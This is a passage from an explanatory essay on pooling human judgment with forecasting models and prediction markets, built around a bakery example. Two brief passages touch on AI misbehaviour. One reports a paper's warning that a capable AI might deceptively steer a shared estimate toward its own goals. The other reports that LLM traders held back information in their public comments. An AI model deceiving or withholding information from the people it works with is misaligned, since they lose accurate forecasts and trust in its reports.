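A manager who can't explain why she expects a slow day tomorrow may still be able to estimate how slow it will be. The bakery could ask her how many loaves it will sell, or how many to add to or subtract from the model's forecast to account for information the model lacks. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) call the second estimate a private information adjustment. They proved in simple mathematical models that asking for this adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast when people make random errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this.

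Suppose the manager always guesses 80 loaves on an ordinary evening, when the model forecasts 100, and guesses 40 when the street is closed. The bakery can work out that she expects the closure to reduce sales by 40 loaves. Her forecasts are too low, but always by the same amount, so the error does no harm.

Now suppose she is inconsistent, and might guess anything from 60 to 100 loaves for the same ordinary evening. When she says 40, she could mean a drop of 20 to 60 loaves. If the bakery asks only for the adjustment, she doesn't have to estimate ordinary sales, which removes that source of random error.

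In symbols, let z be the true effect of what only the manager knows. Her random errors are u when she judges the public information, which the model also has, and r when she judges her private information. Once the bakery has subtracted everything predictable, it is left with

from a full forecast: z + u + r

from an adjustment: z + r

If u is always zero, the two questions are equally good, which matches Ibrahim and colleagues' result for perfectly consistent people. Suppose instead that z, u and r are independent, with typical sizes of 20, 20 and 10 loaves, and the bakery gives the manager's number the best possible weight. Its typical error in estimating z is then 14.9 loaves if it asks for full forecasts and 8.9 if it asks for adjustments, compared with 20 if it ignores her. If the typical size of r rises to 30, the errors are 17.5 and 16.6. Asking for adjustments instead of full forecasts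 helps most when people are erratic about information the model already has but steady about information it lacks.

In the demand experiments of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, the person made the final forecast. Here the person's number is an input, and the algorithm can learn from past outcomes how much weight to give it. This protects the bakery from a manager who habitually overstates the effect of closures.

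The manager can still adjust for something the model has already included. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists this double counting among the reasons adjustments make forecasts less accurate. In one experiment it describes, guidance on when to adjust didn't help. In other studies, people made better adjustments when they could split the judgement into easier steps or look up what had happened in similar circumstances. The bakery could first ask the manager what share of customers come down that street, and then show how many loaves it sold during the last few closures.

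A rating can work the same way as an adjustment. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use people's judgement to tell apart cases that an algorithm can't distinguish. Suppose 100 past evenings look identical in the bakery's records, and the loaves sold out the day after 70 of them. The manager had marked 20 of these evenings "slow" in advance, and the loaves sold out after only 8 of those, compared with 62 of the other 80. Her mark therefore separates evenings with a 40% chance of a sell-out from evenings with a 78% chance, and the model can use it without anyone knowing what she noticed. If the loaves had sold out after 14 of the 20 marked evenings, the rate would have been 70% with or without the mark, so the mark would not have improved the model's prediction.

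### When the model takes the person's word for it

A model can also rely too much on what people tell it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) warns that a model which accepts a user's mistaken statement uncritically may reinforce the misunderstanding and give a wrong answer. Its test, AskBench, has a part called AskOverconfidence as well as one on missing information. People can also steer a model without asserting anything. In the medical trial, several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether their symptoms could be due to stress, which limited what the models could usefully reply.

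How far the model should believe the manager depends on how she knows. Suppose she has only heard a rumour that the street will close, and such rumours go round before 90% of closures and before 10% of other days. Closures happen on 10% of the days when the loaves sell out and on 30% of the others, so the chance of hearing the rumour is

before a day when the loaves sell out: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

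before any other day: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

The rumour roughly halves the model's odds of 9 to 1, which lowers the chance from 90% to about 83%. The model would give 75% if it treated the rumour as a confirmed closure, and 90% if it ignored it. To weigh the rumour correctly, the model needs the information that the manager heard it from a customer and didn't read it on the city's website.

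Conclusions are riskier to pass on than observations. Suppose the manager reports a definite closure and the model lowers its estimate to 75%. She then adds that she expects a slow day, but her only reason is the closure. If the model treated her opinion as new evidence, it would count the closure twice. Dividing the odds by four, as her past record might seem to justify, would lower the estimate to 43%, and the bakery would cancel a batch worth baking. She should tell the model what she saw or heard, and add an overall impression only if it rests on something she hasn't reported.

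The model has less reason to doubt what the manager says about the bakery's aims than what she says about facts. If she says that the bakery would rather throw bread away than run out, the model has no better evidence of what the bakery wants, unless the owner has said otherwise. It can still point out what the policy costs. If the model treated aims and facts with the same scepticism, it would either argue with her about what she wants or accept every rumour.

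### Facts that only a trial can supply

The bakery has to put up a sign at the corner to find out whether it would bring customers round the barrier, because no conversation can establish that. A model can suggest the trial, and it can learn from the result if someone records whether the sign was up as well as the sales. Otherwise the records will mix closures with a sign and closures without one, and the model will learn an average that fits neither.

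The manager could toss a coin on each closure day to decide whether to put the sign out, so that other differences between the days don't confuse the comparison. Suppose after 40 closures, the loaves have sold out on 14 of the 20 days with the sign and on 10 of the 20 without it. A difference that size could easily be luck. The street closes one day in five, so even this much evidence takes 200 days to collect, and by then a rival bakery may have put up its own sign.

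## Exchanging estimates until the two agree

The manager can't always tell the model why she expects a slow day. She may be unable to put her reasons into words, or the forecasting screen may have nowhere to type them. She can still reply to the model's probability with her own. The model gives 90%, she replies with 75%, the model revises its estimate, and they continue until the two numbers match. Neither discloses any evidence, and they don't trade.

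In the simplest case, this takes two messages. If the manager's news is independent of the model's evidence, her reply lowers the odds of selling out from 9:1 to 3:1. A model that can rely on her reasoning can infer that her news is three times as common before slow days as before days when the loaves sell out, and adopt her estimate of 75%. Both then have the pooled estimate, although the model still has no information about the street.

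### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" if they are honest, update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem, started from the same prior, and have common knowledge of their current estimates. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either of them learned anything. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these conditions, the two estimates must be equal, even if neither person has any idea what the other's evidence is.

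To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that the model's estimate is 90% and the manager's is 75%. Consider all the evenings consistent with what is common knowledge. The model's data divide these evenings into groups, and its estimate must be 90% in every group, since otherwise the 90% would not be common knowledge. The loaves therefore sell out on 90% of all these evenings. The manager's knowledge divides the same evenings into different groups, and her estimate must be 75% in every one, so the loaves sell out on 75% of all these evenings, which contradicts the 90%.

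Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example of how little this resembles ordinary conversation. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Bob thinks the chance is 5%. Most people in Alice's position would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. Under Aumann's conditions, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows.

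### Alternating announcements

Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how two people come to agree, but in 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described a procedure. The two people take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on the other's latest announcement. If the number of possible situations is finite, they agree after a finite number of messages.

Suppose that evenings come in eight equally common kinds, and that the loaves sell out after kinds 1, 2, 5 and 6. The model's data show only whether the kind is 1–4 or 5–8. The manager can tell only whether it is 1–5 or 6–8. Tonight is an evening of kind 3. (The bakery's figures in this section are invented.)

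| Message | Estimate | What the other party can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | 50% | Nothing, because the model would give 50% on any evening |
| 2. Manager | 60% | The kind is 1–5, because she would otherwise have said 33% |
| 3. Model | 50% | The kind is 1–4, because the model would have given 100% for kind 5 |
| 4. Manager | 50% | They agree |

The manager learns nothing from the model's first estimate of 50%, but when the model repeats it after receiving her estimate, she can rule out kind 5. To follow this reasoning, each party needs to know how the other sorts evenings into groups, but not which of those groups tonight belongs to.

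### How much the two must tell each other

Aaronson asked whether such conversations might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people still disagree. He proved that they needn't. Two people who share a prior will bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 ÷ (δε²) messages

For a 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points, ε and δ are both 0.1 and the limit is 1,000 messages. That is a lot for a bakery at closing time, but it is the worst case. The limit does not depend on how much either side knows, so it is the same for a model with a billion sales records as for one with a hundred.

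The proof tracks the expected squared error. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, whoever receives a message can form a new estimate whose expected squared error is lower than the sender's by more than δε². The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this reduction can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

The messages can also be very short. Aaronson showed that each person need only compare their estimate with that of an imagined listener, who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no other evidence. They then report whether their own estimate is well above the listener's, well below it or close to it. This raises the limit on the number of messages by a constant factor, but the limit still doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

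Two people who exchange their current estimates can take much longer to agree than necessary. Aaronson constructed a case in which every announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so they need almost 1/ε² messages. They would need only two if they instead sent deliberately blurred pieces of their evidence.

Calculating the updates is harder than sending the messages. Aaronson gave a method that lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners so well that nobody could tell the difference. But its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls the method impractical.

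Since long conversations turned out not to explain disagreement, Aaronson examined the assumption of a shared prior and concluded that it is "fundamentally misguided" for this purpose. For example, Sunday school lessons to some extent give five-year-olds their prior over religions, rather than updating one they share with all other children. Defenders of the assumption can reply that any two people must have had the same prior before the first influence that set them apart. That reply is weak for two people, and weaker for a bakery manager and a model because they have no common starting point.

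### The two hidden coins

Agreement doesn't guarantee that two people have pooled their knowledge. If both ignored their evidence and always said 50%, they would agree immediately. Even perfect reasoners can agree without pooling what they know.

For example, suppose the two traders who each saw only their own fair coin exchange estimates of the chance that the coins differ. Each says 50% whichever way their own coin landed, so neither learns anything from the other. They can repeat the exchange forever without finding the answer, although together they have the information to work it out. The market price can stay at 50 cents for the same reason.

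A bakery could come close to this if street closures kept customers away on ordinary days but brought them in on festival days. If only the manager knew about closures and only the model had the festival calendar, neither fact alone would help much in predicting how many customers would come.

The deadlock depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Alice's coin lands heads 60% of the time, Bob will say 40% when he sees heads and 60% when he sees tails. Alice can then work out what he saw, which tells her the answer. But if her coin lands heads only 51% of the time, Bob will say 49% or 51%. If they stop as soon as their estimates are within five points of each other, they will stop there, knowing almost nothing more about the answer than before.

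### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, dropped both the shared prior and perfect reasoning. Their procedure runs over many days:

1. The model receives its data for the day, and the person observes whatever they can.
2. The model sends a probability.
3. The person replies with their own. If the two are within ε of each other, the conversation ends.
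4. Otherwise the model sends a new probability, which can depend on the conversation so far and on all previous days. If it is within ε of the person's last figure, the conversation ends.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until they agree.
6. Both then see the outcome and can use it on later days.

Each party has to meet a condition called conversation calibration. Take all the evenings when the model opened with 90% and the manager replied with 75%. If her replies are conversation-calibrated, the loaves sold out on 75% of those evenings. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for every later round, so that

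average outcome = v, whenever the other party's last number was v′ and the reply was v

The model must meet the same condition when it replies to her. In practice, the definition allows small errors and groups similar numbers together.

This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which is measured over all her 75% replies together, whatever estimate the model had given before. But it is weaker than perfect reasoning, because it depends only on the latest two numbers and not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues prove that perfect reasoners with a correct prior always meet it.

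Conversation calibration also guards against counting shared information twice. If the model's data already include the city's list of closures, the loaves will sell out on about 90% of the evenings when the model gives 90% and the manager replies with 75%. Her 75% replies then fail the test, and she can see from the record that she should have kept the model's estimate.

Calibrated replies lead to agreement for nearly the same reason as in Aaronson's proof. Suppose the loaves sold out on 30 of the 40 evenings when the model's estimate was 90% and the manager's was 75%. The average squared error on those evenings is 0.21 for the model and 0.1875 for the manager. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between their estimates. Every large disagreement therefore reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero. Given enough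 days, the two estimates come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most about 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson found the same limit for perfect reasoners.

"Enough days" may mean a very large number. Collina and colleagues prove their guarantee for a number of days that grows with 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. A real pair might need far fewer days, but the proof doesn't assure a bakery of that.

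### What the manager would have to do

An engineer can make the model meet its side of the condition by using an efficient algorithm from Collina and colleagues, which turns any forecasting model into one that can take part in the conversation. The converted model's first estimate each day is the same as the original model's, and its later replies become conversation-calibrated whatever the other party does.

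The manager would have to carry out such an algorithm by hand, keeping a record of her replies, sorted by the model's preceding estimate, and correcting herself whenever the outcomes didn't match. If she and the model both rounded to one of ten values, each round would have 100 possible pairs. Estimating a frequency near 50% with a standard error of ten points takes about 25 evenings, so checking every pair would take about 2,500 evenings, or nearly seven years, even if all the pairs were equally common. She could start with the few pairs that come up most often.

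The habits that researchers have found in people who receive AI advice would also interfere with the exchange. If the manager always moves halfway towards the model's estimate, any reply she gives can be right only by luck. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own would probably fail the test too.

Collina and colleagues also describe an easier version in which the two exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. The manager says only "bake extra" or "don't", and the conversation ends when each thinks the other's choice is at most slightly worse than the best action. Her beliefs must be right on average for each pair of recommendations, and with two actions there are only four pairs. The limit on the number of rounds is lower, at about 1/(δε), which is 100 instead of 1,000 at the same tolerances. However, ε now measures a loss in value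 rather than a gap between probabilities.

However, the manager can meet the condition without contributing anything. Suppose the model is calibrated and she repeats its number every evening. The two agree at once, and the loaves sell out on 90% of the evenings when both say 90%, but their estimate uses none of her knowledge of the street.

### When agreement is as good as pooling

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, closed this gap with a stricter condition and an assumption about the kind of knowledge involved.

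The stricter condition is called "no conversation swap regret". It also applies separately to each group of evenings with the same pair of numbers. Within a group, no simple rule based on a party's own information may predict better than the number that party gave. A manager who only repeats the model's number does not meet this condition, because on the evenings when both said 90%, she could have predicted better with the rule "75% if the street is closed, 92% if it is open".

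The assumption, called the weak-learning condition, compares three sets of rules: those that use only the manager's information, those that use only the model's, and those that use both. If some rule that uses both predicts better than a constant guess, such as 50% every day, then some rule that uses only one party's information must also predict better than the constant guess, if only slightly. This must hold for every possible pattern of cases, including any subset of the bakery's evenings.

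If both conditions hold, the final estimates are in the long run at least as accurate as the best of the rules that use both parties' information. Suppose a rule using everything the two know could still separate the evenings when they settled on 75% into better and worse ones. By the weak-learning condition, one party could then do so to some extent with their own information alone. But a party that meets the stricter condition would already have used that information, so the rule can't improve on their estimate.

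The two coins violate the weak-learning condition because a rule that sees both coins is always right, but no rule that sees only one is right more than half the time. Collina and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary for this kind of argument. Whenever it fails, there are cases in which both parties do as well as their own rules allow and a pooled rule would still do better.

Linear rules, which add up a fixed contribution from each fact, do satisfy the condition. The manager and the model can therefore match the best linear rule on their combined information, whatever the truth is. But that rule can be far worse than the pooled estimate. For the two coins, the best linear rule is to say 50% every time, so matching it doesn't help. The guarantee is most useful when facts have separate effects, such as a closure that reduces sales by 40 loaves in any weather.

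Even with linear rules, a conversation can use information that no formula for combining two separate estimates can. Suppose the model forecasts high sales for tomorrow because today's were high, and only the manager knows that 30 of today's loaves went to a one-off wedding order. The order alone doesn't help her predict tomorrow's sales, so her own estimate would be the same without it, and no formula could recover the order from that estimate. Once she hears the model's high forecast, she can use what she knows about the order to lower it. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns rules for combining two fixed estimates, and in a conversation the parties revise their estimates in response to each other.

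The improvement may be slow. For two perfect reasoners, the proven limit on how far they fall short of the best linear rule shrinks with the sixth root of the number of messages, so halving that limit takes 64 times as many messages. The 2025 paper contains no experiments, and Collina and colleagues expect realistic tests with people to be difficult.

### Why a recommendation can hide what a probability reveals

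*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares messages that state probabilities with messages that recommend actions. It constructs a problem in which agreeing on an action leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

In a bakery version, the chance of selling out starts at 50% and changes in three steps of 20, 15 and 10 percentage points. The first fact determines whether the first step goes up or down. The second fact determines whether the next step goes in the same direction as the first or reverses it, and the third fact does the same for the last step. In symbols, each fact b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

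chance = 0.50 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

The model has the first and third facts, and the manager knows the second. To keep things simple, the bakery bakes extra whenever the chance is at least 50%. The table shows the four cases in which the first step goes up:

| Second step | Third step | Chance after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Same direction | 70% | 85% | 95% | Bake extra |
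| Same direction | Reverses | 70% | 85% | 75% | Bake extra |
| Reverses | Same direction | 70% | 55% | 45% | Don't |
| Reverses | Reverses | 70% | 55% | 65% | Bake extra |

Suppose first that they exchange probabilities on an evening like the one in the third row. The model gives 70%, so the manager can infer that the first step went up. She replies with 55%, from which the model can infer that the second step went down. The model's third fact then lowers the estimate to 45%, and the bakery correctly doesn't bake extra.

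Now suppose they exchange only recommendations. The model recommends baking extra. The manager's estimate is either 85% or 55%, and she recommends baking extra in both cases, so her reply gives the model no information about the second fact. Without that fact, the model can't determine which way the third step goes, and its estimate stays at 70%. They agree from the first reply, and repeating their recommendations would never reveal the mistake. When the first step goes down, the same happens in reverse, so the choice is wrong in one case out of four.

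These mistakes do less harm than one would expect from their number, because they happen when the decision is close. The bakery's choice turns out right on 72.5% of evenings with all three facts and on 70% with recommendations alone.

### Correcting distorted probabilities

The advantage of probabilities depends on how well the receiver can interpret them. Shi and colleagues consider two distortions at once. People and models may state more or less confidence than their evidence supports, and they may be drawn towards the number they have just heard:

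stated = 0.50 + c × (true − 0.50) + λ × (previous − 0.50)

If c is 1 and λ is 0, the stated probability is the true one. Suppose instead that the manager is a little timid (c = 0.8) and strongly influenced by the model (λ = 0.9). After the model gives 70%, she says 72% when she should say 55%, and 96% when she should say 85%. A model that is set up to receive an honest 55% or 85% will treat her 72% as 85%, the closer of the two, and so record the second step as a rise when it was a fall.

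The bakery can use the record to correct this without changing her behaviour. If the loaves have sold out on 55% of the evenings when the model gave 70% and she answered 72%, the bakery can replace her 72% with 55% before passing it on. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from the two latest numbers recovers the true probability in this problem, provided there is enough data and the numbers before it were already right. The correction works because 72% and 96% are still different, whereas if she always repeated the model's 70%, there would be nothing to recover.

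### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues then had pairs of language models solve mazes, with each model seeing only half of the maze and the two halves together showing all of it. Each maze had 36 cells and a single correct path. The two models exchanged messages for four rounds before each move up, down, left or right, and one wrong move ended the attempt. The researchers tested GPT-5, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4 on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each.

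For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging proposed moves, or worse, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked only slightly better. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, using that probability and the one before it. All four models improved with the corrections, and after four rounds they solved on average at least twice as many mazes as with the uncorrected probabilities.

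Some of this gain had little to do with pooling knowledge. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any prediction favouring up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better, which is modest evidence that the models can use finer differences between probabilities.

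Another way to get a probability from a model is to ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. This helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers agreed with one another more often than their accuracy justified.

Sending more information didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on full written responses, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it worked alone with the whole maze. A manager should still pass on a fact that can be stated plainly, such as a street closure, because one sentence is much easier to use than another model's long account of half a maze. But when the evidence is hard to convey, a corrected number may be more useful than a long explanation.

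The experiments involved no people, and the models were told to hurry. The clearest support for exchanging probabilities came from small neural networks that Shi and colleagues trained specifically for the mazes. These networks solved more mazes with every round when they exchanged probabilities, but did not improve steadily when they exchanged moves.

### The running estimate as a price

The latest estimate in such a conversation is public and each party can change it, but neither gains or loses by the result, so it is price-like only in the weak sense. The procedures therefore rely on goodwill. A manager loses nothing by answering carelessly, or by repeating the model's estimate to finish sooner. Collina and colleagues assume in their 2025 paper that both parties are honest, and warn that a capable AI system might deceptively steer the outcome towards its own goals.

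The proofs measure progress by how much each message reduces the squared error, and a payment could be based on the same measure. The next day, when the manager has seen whether the loaves sold out, the bakery could calculate how much each message reduced the error and pay her for the improvements she made.

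## Prediction markets with human and machine traders

Paying the manager for every improvement she made to the running estimate would make the estimate price-like in the strong sense. Prediction markets similarly let traders buy and sell tickets that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and a ticket's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. One manager and one model are too few for the usual kind of market, but the economist Robin Hanson designed a version that works with two traders, or even one.

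### Paying for an honest forecast

The payment has to reward honesty, but the most obvious rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose the owner pays the manager one point for each percentage point of probability she gave to what actually happened. (The bakery's figures in this section are invented.) If she believes the chance of selling out is 75%, she earns an average of 62.5 points by saying so and 75 by saying 100%.

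A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if forecasters can't raise their average payment by stating something other than what they believe. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, gives two examples, a quadratic rule that Brier introduced in 1950 and a logarithmic rule that Good introduced in 1952. The logarithmic rule is

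payment = a + b × ln(probability given to what happened)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is a fixed amount, and b sets the size of the stakes. If the manager believes the chance is p and states r, her average payment is

a + b × [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

As r rises, her expected payoff changes at a rate of b × [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. She therefore does best by stating p.

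A scoring rule works well for one forecaster but not for two. If the owner paid the manager and the model's supplier separately, the manager could earn as much as the supplier by copying the model's estimate of 90%. If the manager and the model disagreed, the owner would have two estimates and no way to combine them.

### A market for two traders

Hanson's market scoring rule pays for changes to a shared estimate. Anyone may replace the current estimate with a new one. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score of their own estimate and pay the score of the one they replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, this comes to

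payment = b × ln(new probability of what happened ÷ old probability of what happened)

A trader who repeats the current estimate earns nothing. The number b is the market's liquidity, and the larger it is, the more a trader must bet to move the estimate.

Suppose b is 100 points and the market opens at 50%, the bakery's usual rate. The model moves the estimate to 90%, and the manager, who has heard about the street closure, moves it to 75%.

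| | If the loaves sell out | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Model's account (50% to 90%) | gains 58.8 | loses 160.9 |
| Manager (90% to 75%) | loses 18.2 | gains 91.6 |
| Owner | pays 40.5 | receives 69.3 |

(The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) If the chance really is 75%, the manager gains 9.2 points on average:

0.75 × (−18.2) + 0.25 × 91.6 = 9.2

Any other move would earn her less on average. She would gain 5.9 points by stopping at 85% and 4.2 by going down to 60%, and she would lose 3.8 by going down to 50%. She can't change the estimate she replaces, so her choice affects only the score of her own estimate, and the rule for that score is proper. This assumes that she cares only about her average gain. A manager who dislikes risk might stop short of 75%.

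The rule also penalizes double counting. If the model's data already include the closure, the chance is still 90%, and she loses 7.2 points on average by moving the forecast to 75%, so she has a reason to check the list of the model's inputs first.

She can make the same trade by selling tickets that each pay one point if the loaves sell out. Moving the estimate from 90% to 75% takes about 110 tickets, sold at a price that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 as she sells. Under the logarithmic rule, the number of tickets depends only on the factor by which the odds change. Cutting the odds to a third takes 100 × ln 3, or about 110 tickets, whatever the starting estimate. If her news is independent of the model's evidence, she can therefore work out the right trade from the strength of her news, without looking at the price.

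The owner has to subsidise the market. Since each trader settles with the previous one, the owner pays only for the difference between the first estimate and the last. If the first estimate is 50%, the owner pays at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 points. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that eliciting an estimate from a group this way costs no more than eliciting it from one person.

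Without a subsidy, the manager might find nobody to trade with. If she offered to sell tickets at 90 cents, a sensible buyer who knew nothing about the street would take her offer as a sign that the tickets were worth less than that.

### When it pays to wait or mislead

The argument for honest trading applies only to a single trade. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) showed in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that a trader who will trade again may gain by first letting others act on less information.

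In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and the market is about whether *both* coins landed heads. With fair coins it opens at 25%. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again. With b at 100, her average gains are:

| Alice's coin | If she bets honestly at once | If she waits for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 14.4 | 34.7 |
| Tails | 28.8 | 34.7 |

Bob will move the estimate to 0% if his coin landed tails and to 50% if it landed heads. If it landed heads, Alice knows the answer and earns 69.3 points by correcting him. That happens half the time, so waiting earns her 34.7 points on average, whichever way her own coin landed.

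She can also bluff. If her coin landed tails, she can raise the estimate to 50% as though it had landed heads. She loses 40.5 points by doing this, but if Bob has heads and believes her, he will raise the estimate much further, and she can profit by bringing it back down. Bob would learn to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues worked out the result when Alice can only bet honestly or pretend to have heads. With fair coins, their formula implies that she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails, and that Bob, when he has heads, raises the estimate only to 75%.

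The street closure gives the manager no such reason to wait. If, among days with the same outcome, the closure is independent of the model's evidence, Chen and colleagues' proof applies, and betting honestly at once is the only equilibrium. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended this into a general rule that traders rush to use their information when each piece is worth less to someone who already has the others, and delay as long as possible when each is worth more in combination. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) gives the intuition that whoever bets second effectively sees both pieces. A manager who knew about closures that helped sales only on festival days would do well to wait until the model's bet had revealed whether there was a festival.

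*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) studied traders with normally distributed information and found that reporting honestly and promptly stops being a trader's best response when the traders' signals are too strongly correlated.

The simplest remedy for a bakery is to let the model and the manager move once each. But then the model can't respond to the manager's move, and the bakery loses any information that a longer exchange of estimates would have revealed. Chen and colleagues propose making later moves count for less. If Alice's second move counted for only 40%, waiting would earn her 13.9 points, less than she would earn by being honest with either result. Chen and colleagues prove that with suitable discounting the price approaches the estimate based on everyone's information, though it may take many rounds.

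### People and software agents in the same market

Nagar and Malone (2011), in *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*, put people and software agents into the same markets and found that they forecast better together than separately. Nagar (2013), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*, describes the experiment in detail. In 20 sessions, groups of 15 to 19 people watched video of an American football game that stopped just before each of 20 plays. At each stop, they had three and a half minutes to trade on whether the team would run or pass. Ten neural-network agents joined them for half of the plays, and also traded without people in separate sessions. The agents' inputs for each play were the down (which attempt it was), how many yards the team needed, and whether the previous play had been a pass.

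| Traders | Average squared error | Plays predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.197 | 69.5% |
| Agents | 0.172 | 71.0% |
| People and agents | 0.150 | 83.0% |

A forecaster who always said 50% would have had a squared error of 0.25. The gain came at least partly from context that the agents lacked. Before two of the passes, the team lined up in a "shotgun" formation, which football fans associate with passing. On these plays, the human markets put the chance of a pass at 70% and 77%, while the agents put it at 31% and 14.5%.

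All 20 plays came from one game, and the agents were simple even for their time. The experiment also doesn't show that a market was necessary. Nagar reported that mixing people and agents helped regardless of how their forecasts were combined, and was unsure whether markets would do better than a simple average.

Another group built markets on whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. They began with trained agents alone, and *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) describes early tests with people. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, report the full experiments, which they ran in April 2023. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications. Ninety-seven researchers traded on 30 findings in six fields, with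 $25 for each market, and kept what they had at the end in one market out of every five, drawn at random. The prices moved by the logarithmic rule. The table gives the average gap between the final price and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Field | People | Agents | People and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.452 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
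| Education | – | 0.458 | 0.488 |
| Marketing | – | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Political science | – | 0.480 | 0.386 |

A constant price of 50 cents would score 0.5, so none of these markets did very well. The mixed markets beat the agents in four of the six fields. But in the three fields that also had markets of people alone, those markets did slightly better on average (0.443) than the mixed ones (0.453). With only five findings in each field, one unexpected result can change the ranking.

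The agents had little to contribute. On their own, they priced all 30 findings between 61 and 76 cents, although only just over half replicated. People trading alone priced one psychology finding, which failed to replicate, at 17 cents, but its price ended at 57 cents when the agents traded too. Each agent had $500 to trade with, twenty times as much as a person, though the researchers had adjusted the market's settings to balance the two groups' influence. A market gives more weight to traders with more money, which helps if they earned it by being right, but the researchers had given the agents theirs.

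### Language models as traders

Language models can use far more information than these agents, but to pool dispersed knowledge they also have to work out what others know from how the price moves. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 1,772 markets with the logarithmic rule. In each market, three language models traded on private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. In the easiest version, a trader had to reason about only one other trader's clue. The hardest version was based on a logic puzzle in which people must work out what others have inferred from one another's behaviour.

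The median market gave the right answer a probability of nearly 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the third, and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than guessing. Galanis notes that people reach a similar limit. In April 2026, Galanis tested three stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they did better in the first three versions. In the hardest, their markets failed about as often, but tended to end near 50% instead of giving the wrong answer a high probability.

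Letting the models post public comments didn't make the prices more accurate. In 99% of the markets, the models held back information on average, and their comments were much shorter than their private reasoning. They became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when several rounds remained. Galanis concludes that the models were not planning ahead. Even so, a bakery that tells its model to maximise winnings may get less information from it than one that asks for advice.

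Much of the recent research compares a model's forecasts with prices in markets where people trade. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested Bridgewater's forecasting system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets and found it slightly less accurate than the market price. Combining the system's forecasts with the price gave better forecasts than the price alone, so the system must have had some information that the price didn't reflect. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a similar benefit in markets where people bet on which words companies would mention when presenting their earnings.

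Models have since caught up with market prices on some tests. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the leading models did about as well as the market when they could search for information, but every model did worse than the market without search. On the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, the best of four models had a squared-error score of 0.471 against the market's 0.469, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026).

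Such near-ties can mean that a model has copied the price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that every model given the market price moved its forecast towards it without reliably beating it. To find out what a model adds, researchers have to record its forecast before showing it the price.

### What such a market needs

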